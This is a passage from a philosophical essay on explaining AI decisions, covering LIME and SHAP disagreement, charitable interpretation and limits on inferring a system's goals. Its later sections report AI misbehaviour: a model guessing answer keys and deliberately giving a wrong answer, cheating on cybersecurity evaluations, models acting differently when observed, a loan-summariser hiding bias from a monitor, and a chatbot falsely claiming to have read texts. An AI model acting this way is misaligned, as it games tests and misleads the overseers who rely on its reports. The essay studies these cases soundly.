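On a less demanding view, the weights are already useful enough. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that methods like LIME can sometimes provide "justificatory reasons" similar to those a neuroradiologist gives for a diagnosis. On his account, the weights let developers and users check whether features like race or gender unduly affected an output. A feature's exact role matters less for this check, since a large weight on race would be alarming whether race was a reason or a disabler.

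A small weight on race is only weak evidence that the system ignores race. If race lowered the scores of some applicants and raised those of others, the effects could cancel out in a wide neighbourhood and leave a small weight. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate explanations of this kind to hide a feature the system uses.

### When methods disagree

The main alternative to LIME is SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP starts from a reference case and adds April's features one at a time, in every possible order. Each feature's figure is the average change in the score when it is added. If the reference is an applicant with neither Yale nor a bribe, adding Yale first raises the score by 0.3, and adding it after the bribe changes nothing, so Yale gets 0.15. The bribe gets −0.35. In this small example, these figures match those from the equally weighted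 LIME model. But if the reference is a Yale graduate without a bribe, Yale gets 0 and the bribe gets −0.5.

In more realistic cases, the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. One participant had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan and another in which it counted against denial. For anyone who wants reasons, this conflict is much worse than a disagreement about how strongly the bankruptcy counted.

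Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of a photo in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), but two other methods, which rank individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

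*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a study of credit risk. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. Home ownership ranked first for LIME but eleventh for SHAP. A rejected borrower who asked for the main reason could therefore get an answer from LIME that wasn't in SHAP's top ten.

Some of this conflict is only apparent, because the methods measure different things. The bribery example shows how this can happen. Taking an applicant with neither feature as the reference, one can measure the effect of each feature in at least three ways:

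| What one measures | Yale | Bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the feature by itself | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average over all orders (SHAP) | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| Effect of adding the feature when the other is present | 0 | −0.5 |

Every number here is correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is right, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) holds that explanations have no universal ground truth. That seems right if it means that no single row is the true importance of Yale. But an explanation can still get facts about the system wrong. Deleting Yale from April's application leaves her score the same, so an explanation that implies otherwise is mistaken.

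Instead of choosing a favourite method, a developer could treat a large disagreement between methods as a sign that one fact may be disabling or attenuating another. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) proves that when methods treat missing features in the same way but count combined effects differently, their results differ only because of interactions between features. The figures for Yale range from 0 to 0.3, and the interaction with the bribe is exactly 0.3.

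Herbinger and colleagues use this idea to make the methods agree. They divide cases into groups within which the features interact as little as possible, then explain each group separately. For April's system, this would separate applicants with a bribe from those without. Yale would then be worth 0 in one group and 0.3 in the other by all three measures, and comparing the groups would reveal the disabler. In tests on three kinds of model that predict bicycle rentals, a single split reduced the disagreement between the first and last measures to 26–30% of its original size, and three levels of splits reduced it to 3–4%. They warn that the procedure needs many groups when effects change gradually, and an explanation with dozens of groups would be hard to use.

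The 2019 paper *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* also presents interactions between features as a possible problem. It gives an example in which LIME and SHAP assigned opposite signs to three features of the same case, and recommends a method that explicitly tests for interactions.

Other disagreements are just noise. LIME uses randomly altered copies of the case, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when he repeated each explanation. But SHAP was more sensitive to how he recorded people's ages. When he grouped the ages into bands and kept the classifier the same, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Among people whose predicted class stayed the same,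 SHAP's figure for age changed a lot for 45% to 94%, depending on the condition. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so a claim that age mattered more than income would have been safer in that study than a claim about how much age mattered.

Explanations can also differ because the systems themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different kinds of model and found that models that agreed in their predictions still differed in which features mattered. Two systems might reach the same decision for different reasons, as two managers can when they reject the same applicant, so this need not be a fault in SHAP. But if Herbert's company replaced its system with another that made the same recommendations, it couldn't keep using the old explanations.

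### From the system's reasons to facts about applicants

A faithful explanation of how the system treats frequent moves doesn't by itself show that people who move often do worse work. Herbert might think the system's good record supplies the missing evidence. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfect record couldn't supply it, however faithful the explanation. Their argument concerns scientists who train a model on data about, say, a disease and then use explanations of the model to learn about the disease, but it applies equally well to hiring.

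A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. Oh and Jin point out that neither reliability nor faithfulness involves comparing how the model reaches its predictions with how the outcomes come about. They support this with three cases.

In the first case, which is real, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the explanations were faithful in this respect. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease. They helped only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

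In the second case, testing at new hospitals doesn't help. Suppose sick patients lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A network that responds to the position will make the same predictions as one that responds to the disease, so no measure of accuracy can distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish them, but researchers would have to create one by altering an existing image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do either, they need knowledge about X-rays that they can't get from the network's record or the explanation.

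In the third case, the model gives the right answer for every possible input. Oh and Jin argue that even this model might work quite differently inside from the thing it predicts, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

They distinguish two readings of an explanation of a reliable model. They reject the strong reading, on which the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works. On the weak reading, it shows how the phenomenon might work, which gives researchers a hypothesis to investigate. They accept this reading only with outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from similar cases, or an experiment.

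The third case seems less convincing than the others. Oh and Jin include in a phenomenon's structure its "counterfactual" organisation, meaning what would have happened if things had been different. If a system correctly predicted how each applicant would do, and how they would have done with fewer moves or another degree, a faithful account of what its predictions depend on would also be true of the applicants. That would be enough for Herbert, who doesn't need to know the mechanism. But a system that learns from past employees has data on only one history for each of them, so this possibility gives him little reassurance.

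The argument applies when someone treats the system's motivating reasons as normative reasons. It is not an objection to searching for the motivating reasons, which are facts about the system. Suppose one recruitment agency had supplied nearly all the past employees who moved often, and it sent people to jobs that didn't suit them. The system might predict well by counting moves, and an explanation citing the moves would be faithful, even though moving often doesn't make someone a worse employee. On the weak reading, Herbert would take the explanation as a suggestion to check the company's records. If he found that frequent movers from other agencies had done well, he would have grounds to put April, who applied directly, back on the shortlist.

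## Interpreting a system as rational

Charitable interpretation, like LIME, starts from a record of what a system does with different inputs. The interpreter looks for beliefs and aims that would make the system's behaviour sensible, rather than fitting a formula to the record as LIME does. The method comes from philosophers who wanted to know how anyone could understand a complete stranger.

### Interpreting a stranger

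The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator meeting a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", then points at other things, asks "Gavagai?" and notes whether the speaker agrees. Quine's student Donald Davidson developed this into the problem of *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances, and has to find out what the speaker means and believes. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a speaker who holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby.

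When someone standing in the rain says something in a language we don't know, the sentence probably means that it is raining. But it could mean that the sun is shining, if the speaker wrongly believes that it is. Which sentences people hold true depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and Davidson argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out both at once. This is why interpreters need a principle of charity. If they assume that the speaker believes it is raining, only the meaning is still unknown, and they can check their guess on other rainy days.

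Beliefs and desires raise the same problem even without language. Suppose the hiring system ranks April last. It might want to find good employees and believe she would be a bad one, or it might want to ruin the company and believe she would be an excellent one. More rankings won't settle which explanation is right, because we can explain all of them as sabotage by reversing both the system's aim and every belief.

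Lewis (1974) posed a more general version of the problem in *Radical Interpretation*. His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history and every particle in his body, and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, rather than to propose a practical method, and he assumed that two physically identical Karls couldn't differ in what they believe. A company that owns an AI system is closer to this interpreter's position than anyone studying a human being, since it has every weight and can run the system on any input. But it would still need principles that connect these facts to beliefs and desires.

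Lewis lists six, all of which he takes from common sense:

- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, allowing for his evidence and training.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he tries to say things only when they are true, and expects the same of others.
- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
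- *Manifestation*: what he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes.
- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on language. He preferred to work out beliefs and desires first, treating speech as just more behaviour, and meanings afterwards. This difference matters for the hiring system because the system produces only a ranking. Davidson's method needs sentences that the system holds true, while Lewis's can at least begin without them.

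Lewis makes the Rationalization Principle precise with decision theory. Karl's action should have the highest expected value, given his beliefs and desires. Suppose the hiring system's aim assigns 1 point if a shortlisted applicant stays, −1 if she leaves, and 0 if she isn't shortlisted. If p is the probability the system assigns to April leaving, shortlisting her has an expected value of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Not shortlisting her is rational only if p is at least 50%. But if a departure scores −4 instead of −1, the expected value is 1 − 5p, and a probability of 20% is enough.

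So we can't tell from April's rejection whether the system assigns a high probability to her leaving or just gives a lot of weight to that risk. Herbert would want to know which. He could check the probability against the company's records, but how much a departure matters depends on the company's priorities. If the system takes the type of job into account, he could also see how it ranks April for a temporary post, where an early departure would matter little.

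### Four kinds of charity

Philosophers disagree about what charity should maximise. Quine, who credited the name "principle of charity" to Neil Wilson, wanted translators to make as many of the speaker's sentences true as possible, because a translation that makes the speaker say a lot of silly things is probably wrong. Davidson wanted to make the speaker intelligible and rational, which sometimes means attributing a false belief to them.

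Lewis would attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. In Lewis's more exact version, a single method of learning from evidence should lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to Karl's beliefs. Similarly, a single set of basic values should lead from our beliefs to our desires and from Karl's beliefs to Karl's desires.

Timothy Williamson argues that we should choose the interpretation that gives a speaker the most knowledge, not the most true beliefs. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain why with his example of Alex, who thinks he can read people's characters from their faces. Alex sees Bea and says that she has three character traits. Bea has none of them, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has all three. To make Alex's beliefs true, we would have to take "she" to refer to Ceres, which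 is absurd, since Alex is obviously talking about Bea. On Williamson's principle, "she" refers to Bea, because Alex can see her and so knows at least that she is in front of him. If "she" referred to Ceres, his three beliefs would be true only by luck, so they wouldn't be knowledge.

The four principles can lead to different conclusions about an AI system. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a conversation in which ChatGPT confidently gave a writer named Guinzburg the impression that it was reading her texts, although it never retrieved them. Suppose, to simplify, that it told her "I have read your texts".

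- *Maximise truth.* We look for a meaning that makes the sentence true. Perhaps "your texts" refers to similar texts in ChatGPT's training data, just as "she" might refer to Ceres.
- *Maximise rationality.* We keep the usual meaning and look for beliefs and aims that make the assurance a good idea. Perhaps ChatGPT wants to please Guinzburg, knows that it hasn't read anything, and expects the assurance to please her. In that case, it is lying.
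- *Attribute what we would have believed in its place.* ChatGPT has the conversation to go on, along with training on text by people, who have usually read what they offer to discuss. We might have concluded from this that we had read the texts. In that case, it has made an honest mistake.
- *Maximise knowledge.* ChatGPT received Guinzburg's request, so it knows what she asked for, and it is talking about her texts rather than similar ones. It doesn't know what they contain, because nothing connected it to them.

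The first principle gives the worst result here, because an interpretation that made ChatGPT's sentence true would hide what was wrong with it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* gives ChatGPT's words their plain meaning and argues that this sets a standard ChatGPT can't meet.

Telling a lie from a mistake is harder. Suppose a language model told Herbert that it had read April's references when it hadn't, and he wanted to know which it was. He could repeat the request with a clear notice that no file had opened. If the model still said it had read them, an honest mistake would be less plausible. He could also tell the model that he would much rather hear that it hadn't read them. If it still said it had, it would be less plausible that it was trying to please him.

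### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett turned this kind of interpretation into a general method of prediction. He distinguishes three "stances", and Zerilli bases an account of AI explanations on them.

- From the *physical stance*, one predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. This works for anything in principle but is rarely practical.
- From the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing works as its design requires. For example, a diagram of a chainsaw's moving parts is much more useful for predicting what it will do than fundamental physics.
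- From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires.

Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Someone who knew its code could in principle calculate its next move, but it is much easier to predict the move by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. If it has 30 legal moves, a good player can rank them and predict that it will choose one of the best four. Four moves picked at random would include the computer's choice only 13% of the time, so the player could do far better than chance without knowing anything about the program.

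We can take the intentional stance towards an alarm clock too, but doing so saves no effort in predicting what the clock will do. Dennett calls something an intentional system only if the stance is useful for predicting a lot of its behaviour.

In his 1991 article *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that beliefs understood this way are real in the way that a pattern in a picture is real, rather than a convenient fiction. For example, a grid of 900 squares might have alternating black and white bands, with nine squares in the wrong colour. One could list the colours of all 900 squares, or just describe the bands and list the nine exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description, even an imperfect one. Similarly, a system has a belief if attributing the belief captures a pattern in its behaviour that a list of separate responses would miss.

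On Dennett's view, we can attribute a belief to a network without finding a part of it that stands for the belief, so distributed representation is no obstacle. Jerry Fodor disagreed, holding that beliefs exist as distinct states beneath the behaviour. But Dennett's view also makes it hard to distinguish the toy network from the clerk who looks up the same scores in a printed table, since both produce the same pattern.

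### When beliefs and aims are enough

Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified. The explanation has to be brief, so that the person affected can understand it, and has to predict significantly better than chance what the system would do with other inputs. It doesn't have to describe the steps inside the system.

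His reasoning is that we can judge a decision only if we know which considerations were at work. If the considerations in an explanation allow us to predict the system's other decisions, that is evidence that they really were at work. Prediction alone isn't enough, since someone could predict the decisions by running a copy of the system without understanding any of them. (Zerilli also argues that we accept explanations of this kind from human decision-makers.)

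Such an explanation gives people who know what good lending or sentencing looks like enough information to judge the decision for themselves, but it doesn't show that the decision was good.

Zerilli's main example is a neural network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend from 80 facts about them. Those facts are like beliefs about the prisoner. The network also has the equivalent of general beliefs, which it acquired in training, and Zerilli suggests what a crude version of these might look like:

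1. If the seriousness of the offence is above 8 (out of 10) and the prisoner's age is above 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
2. If the number of episodes on the prisoner's record is above some limit, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
3. If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

Suppose a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender committed a category 7 offence. The first rule gives low risk because the seriousness is not above 8 and the age is not above 21. A first offender should be below the second rule's limit, and good behaviour gives low risk under the third. We can therefore predict that the network will classify this prisoner as low risk.

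People can also criticise the rules. The first rule rates a 20-year-old who committed the most serious kind of offence as low risk, and a parole board might reasonably object. In Zerilli's own example, a tool associates criminality with being Hispanic and having a sibling with a conviction for union picketing. Knowing about this association would be enough to challenge the tool's decision in court.

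However, the rules can conflict. A well-behaved 30-year-old with a category 9 offence is high risk by the first rule and low risk by the third, and nothing in the list determines which rule takes priority. Herbert had the same problem when he knew which facts the hiring system used but not how they affected each other. Zerilli's requirement that the explanation predict outputs would at least reveal the gap, but adding the missing priority would make the explanation longer.

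Successfully predicting a system's outputs is also weaker evidence of the considerations behind them than it seems, as Zerilli's example of race and reoffending showed. The test would have to include artificial cases, such as pairs of prisoners who differ only in race.

Dressel and Farid found that a prisoner's age and number of previous convictions predict reoffending as accurately as a risk tool that used 137 variables. Zerilli cites their study to support the idea that a few beliefs can be enough, but he takes it to show that these two facts alone predict the tool's output. That doesn't follow, because two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about many prisoners.

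It is also unclear how much talk of beliefs adds to an explanation. Zerilli allows that other explanations may work just as well if they are brief and predictive. "The system believes that three employers in four years is a bad sign" predicts no more than "three employers in four years lowers the score". Only the first faces Graff's objection that such systems lack the attitudes that reasons require.

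### A trivial goal

The reoffending tool's desires are harder to identify than its beliefs. A thermostat's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and a chess program's goal is to win. But the reoffending tool merely reproduces the responses it learned in training, so one could say its goal is just to do what it does.

Zerilli concedes that this goal is trivial compared with the tool's beliefs, but he argues that we still need it for prediction. Even if we know which facts a parole officer associates with reoffending, we can't predict her decision unless we assume she is trying to assess the risk accurately, since she might secretly stand to gain from a particular prisoner's release. Such a tool has no hidden motives, so we can safely assume it will act on its beliefs.

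The hiring system's goal seems less obvious. It could be to find good employees, or to rate candidates as past managers would have. If the managers rated people fairly, we would expect the same ratings from a system with either goal. But if they marked people down for career breaks, we would expect only a system with the second goal to do the same. An interpreter who charitably attributed the first goal would miss this bias.

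### When a deeper explanation is necessary

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need to know more about how a system works, most obviously when an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims doesn't predict its behaviour well. Engineers also need more detail to repair or improve a system. He suggests that we should expect a fuller explanation of very simple systems, because what they do hardly resembles making a decision.

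Sometimes we know the system's reason but can't tell whether it is a good one. For example, a system might associate asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia. Doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively when they get pneumonia, but the association looks absurd to anyone who doesn't know this, and no amount of detail about the system's internal steps would reveal how hospitals treat these patients. Zerilli acknowledges that even a rich explanation of a system can leave such a correlation unexplained, and thinks it would be rash to dismiss the system's finding for that reason. Herbert would be in this position if he learned that the system predicts that people with April's strengths will leave, but couldn't find out whether they do.

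### What a score means

Cappelen and Dever ask what makes a system's output mean anything. Their question applies to the earlier assumption that a low score means the system expects April to do badly. In their example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. The network has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. Lucie can watch every calculation and still not understand why 550 is about her creditworthiness. With different training data, the same program might have predicted people's political affiliation instead.

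Cappelen and Dever argue that meaning depends largely on things outside the system, a view known as externalism, so they think looking inside the network is the wrong approach. Similarly, a banknote's value depends on how people use it, so nobody could discover why it is valuable by examining its threads.

Cappelen and Dever model this on Saul Kripke's theory of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone at the end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him. The theory doesn't apply directly to SmartCredit, which has never named anything and has no intention of using words as others do. But Cappelen and Dever think these requirements reflect how humans happen to communicate, rather than what is necessary for meaning. They propose removing such human details from existing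 theories while keeping the general structure.

In their version, training replaces the naming ceremony. SmartCredit's outputs are about being high risk because people labelled past borrowers as high or low risk, and the training procedure adjusted SmartCredit until its outputs came close to those labels.

This leaves open whether the output is about the property that the labelled cases really share or the one that the labellers meant to record. Suppose the managers who rated past employees meant to record how well they worked, but marked people down for changing jobs. If the managers' intention determines what the output is about, April's low score means that she would do bad work, which may be false. If the shared property determines it, the score might mean only that these managers would have given her a low rating, which may be true.

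The choice can also depend on how the training procedure penalises errors. Suppose SmartCredit gives a high-risk borrower a 0.1% chance of being high risk instead of 1%. One common measure of error, log-loss, increases by half, while another, the Brier score, increases by less than 2%. Training a network to minimise log-loss would therefore put more weight on avoiding confident mistakes. If the network's worst mistakes were about bitcoin speculators, its output might fit "is a bitcoin speculator or otherwise high risk" better than "is high risk".

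To decide such cases, Cappelen and Dever adapt Williamson's principle. They would choose the theory of meaning that maximises what *we* learn from the system, rather than what the system knows. What a score means then depends partly on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them. Oddly, a change in the bank's lending policy could therefore change that meaning even if the network stayed the same. This may be acceptable for a measuring instrument, but it is awkward for anyone who wants the system's own reasons. Cappelen and Dever leave for later how to interpret SmartCredit as denying a loan for a reason.

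Philosophers disagree about whether language models can inherit meaning from people in a similar way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that human chains of communication extend to a model's use of names, but holds that the model's outputs can still be meaningful and true. If literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, then ChatGPT's assurance to Guinzburg was neither a lie nor a mistake.

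### Beliefs and desires in language models

Interpretation offers a way to resist the claim that language models have no intentions. *Interpretationism* is roughly the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

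Language models seem able to use new names for new things, which is a problem for the idea that a model is like a library, passing on what people have written but contributing no meaning of its own. If a model invents a nickname for a group of applicants and goes on using it, no human author gave the nickname its meaning. That meaning would be easy to explain if the model intended to refer to the group. Interpretationists can say that it did, as long as attributing the intention explains the model's behaviour well.

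This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because, as Lederman and Mahowald stress, interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Zerilli claims less about the simpler tools he discusses, saying only that something in them plays the role that beliefs and desires play when we interpret people.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) considers both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) quotes an argument by Goldstein and Levinstein for relying on representations, which is that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to the models' internals. David Chalmers has proposed a research programme of looking for beliefs and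 desires in those internals.

Friedman and Duede reply that internal evidence can't replace observing what a model does in many situations. One of their examples is the difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it, where accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can vary with what is at stake. A representation inside the model might influence its outputs in a similar way whether the model believes the claim or only accepts it.

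Suppose a language model recommends against hiring April on the grounds that people who often change jobs soon leave. Herbert could give it records showing that such people stay as long as anyone else. If it kept making the claim, that would count against interpreting the claim as a belief that responds to evidence. He could also ask about job changes in a conversation unrelated to hiring. If the model made the claim only when screening applicants, it might be accepting a rule of thumb for that purpose.

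These tests assume that the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Zerilli could set this worry aside for tools that only assign risk scores. Friedman and Duede warn that language models might behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them, so an interpreter would also have to test them in situations that look like ordinary use.

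## Where charitable interpretation fails

Suppose someone could watch the hiring system handle every possible applicant, and knew that being observed never changed its behaviour. They still couldn't work out its goals from its behaviour alone, because too many interpretations would fit.

### Three interpretations of one rejection

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. Their proof splits an agent into a *reward function*, which gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes any biases. An interpretation fits if its planner and reward function together produce exactly what the agent does.

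Suppose the hiring system can either shortlist April or reject her, and it rejects her. At least three interpretations fit:

| Interpretation | Value of shortlisting | Value of rejecting | How the system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 1 | takes the action with the higher value |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −1 | takes the action with the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | rejects her by a fixed rule, whatever the values |

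One can build the same three interpretations for every other applicant, so more observations won't distinguish between them. Any values would fit the third kind of system, since its values make no difference to what it does.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an interpretation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the system's behaviour has 1,000 characters. No interpretation can be much shorter than this, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour. The three interpretations in the table need only slightly more than 1,000 characters. The rational one, for example, needs only the program for the behaviour plus a rule that whatever the system does is worth 1 and anything else is worth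 0. All three are therefore about as simple as an interpretation can be.

A more sensible interpretation might be that the system wants employees who will stay but exaggerates the risk from short careers. This interpretation is probably longer, since it has to specify how much the system exaggerates in each kind of case. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about people, who will pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number. A full interpretation would have to quantify this bias, including how it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the sensible interpretation is longer but don't prove it.

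Whatever its length, the sensible interpretation has a reversed version that is almost exactly as long. On the reversed version, the system wants employees who will leave, and consistently does what is worst by its own standards. To get it, one only has to add a minus sign to the values and another to the planner. So simplicity can't even tell us whether the system is on the company's side. (This assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent one in which the correct interpretation is a single character, but they would have to know the correct interpretation first.)

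The result is awkward for Dennett, who counts a belief as real if attributing it captures a pattern that shortens the description of behaviour. The pattern may be real, but attributing opposite aims describes it just as briefly. Dennett could rightly reply that the choice between them makes no difference to prediction, but it matters once someone acts on the interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with machines that will try to give people what they want, and a machine that adopted the reversed interpretation would try to give them the opposite.

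Charity rules out the anti-rational and indifferent interpretations by assuming that the system chooses sensibly given its values. But the rational interpretation in the table isn't much use, because under it the system values doing exactly what it does. Zerilli attributes this trivial goal to the reoffending tool, and a system with that goal can never make a mistake. To say that the system was wrong about April, an interpreter has to assume that it values something else, such as finding good employees. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that people can't get them from observation alone.

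Charitable interpretation can still work despite this proof. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's aims, so they must already share some normative assumptions. This agreement has limits, since they also cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. With an AI system, an interpreter can also use facts about its training, which the proof leaves out. The hiring system's training favoured high scores for people with good ratings, so sabotage is a far-fetched interpretation. But the training doesn't settle whether the system aims to find good employees or to rate people as past managers would have.

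### Success by a shortcut

Charitable interpretation is most tempting when a system performs well, because good reasons are the obvious explanation for good results. A charitable interpreter would have assumed that DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks detected signs of disease in the lungs, but the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right on the X-rays.

Language models also take shortcuts. Anthropic used automated classifiers to look for biased reasoning in the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. The classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of training episodes, depending on the stage, and 15.5% of the flagged episodes involved guessing what was in the answer key. In one example, the model worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6, because it thought the key probably listed 6. If the key did list 6, the answer would be marked correct, and someone who saw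 only the answer would credit the model with believing it.

Such behaviour affects the tests people use to decide what models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cybersecurity skills. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model used the skill the test was meant to measure.

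Lewis's version of charity works better for shortcuts than the others do, because the interpreter attributes the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence. The X-ray networks had labelled images and no knowledge of medicine. A person with the same images, who didn't know they showed lungs, might well have noticed that certain markers went with certain labels. An interpreter who keeps this in mind will look for shortcuts before attributing medical beliefs to the networks.

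This requires knowing what else the training images had in common. It also requires images that show either the shortcut or the disease but not both. Such images may not be available, as in Oh and Jin's example of the patients' positions.

### Concepts that people lack

Charitable interpreters also assume that they have words for what the system believes. This assumption would be false if a network used concepts with no equivalent among ours, as Baum and colleagues fear. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argued that nobody can make sense of such a possibility.

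Davidson began with what it would mean for someone to have completely different concepts from ours. They would say many true things in their language, but we couldn't translate any of them. But we explain what makes a foreign sentence true by using our own words. For example, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining, where "it is raining" translates the German. Davidson thought that without any translation, we don't know what we mean by calling the sentences true, and we have no good reason to think that the sounds are a language.

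Davidson argued that even if only a few concepts differ, we can't clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in opinion. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", a boat that differs from a ketch in the position of its smaller mast. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. You have to decide which explanation makes better sense of everything else he says, and you can only do this if the two of you agree about most things.

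Some odd features of networks fit this argument well. One neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No English word covers all three, but "parts of cats or fronts of cars" describes them well enough. We can understand a system that groups these things together even though we would never do so ourselves.

AlphaFold is a harder case. Its associations concern proteins, which people also study, so Davidson's argument gives some reason to think that we could describe those associations. But the description might have millions of terms, and nobody could use it as a reason for anything. The argument shows at most that a translation is possible, while Herbert needs one he can read.

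The argument also helps less with systems that don't use language. Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, and AlphaFold holds no sentences true. If we failed to interpret it, then on Davidson's view we would have more reason to deny that it has concepts than to conclude that it has alien ones. That may be right, but we would then have no reasons to report for its outputs.

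### Role play and changing beliefs

It may be impossible to find a single set of beliefs behind a language model's sentences, even though anyone can read them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem because it affects tools for detecting deception by AI systems. To test such a tool, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and the right label depends on what the model believes and intends.

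Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators just by its shape. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may still whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner thinks. Smith and colleagues call only a third kind strategic, such as that of a poker player who bluffs to make an opponent believe something false and wouldn't bother if the opponent could see the cards.

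One of their examples resembles April's case. Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. It might have planned to hide its bias from the monitor, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

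Fictional scenarios make interpretation even harder. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in an invented scenario that encourages deception, and the model may just be playing the part. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may have been honest both times.

Inconsistency across conversations is a serious problem for charitable interpretation, which works by finding one set of beliefs and aims that makes sense of a lot of behaviour. Suppose Herbert's language model agrees in one conversation that people who move frequently soon leave, and denies it in another. An interpreter could attribute contradictory beliefs to the model, or treat each conversation as the work of a separate believer. The second option keeps each believer rational, but it leaves very little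 evidence about any of them and no basis for predicting what the model will do in the next conversation.

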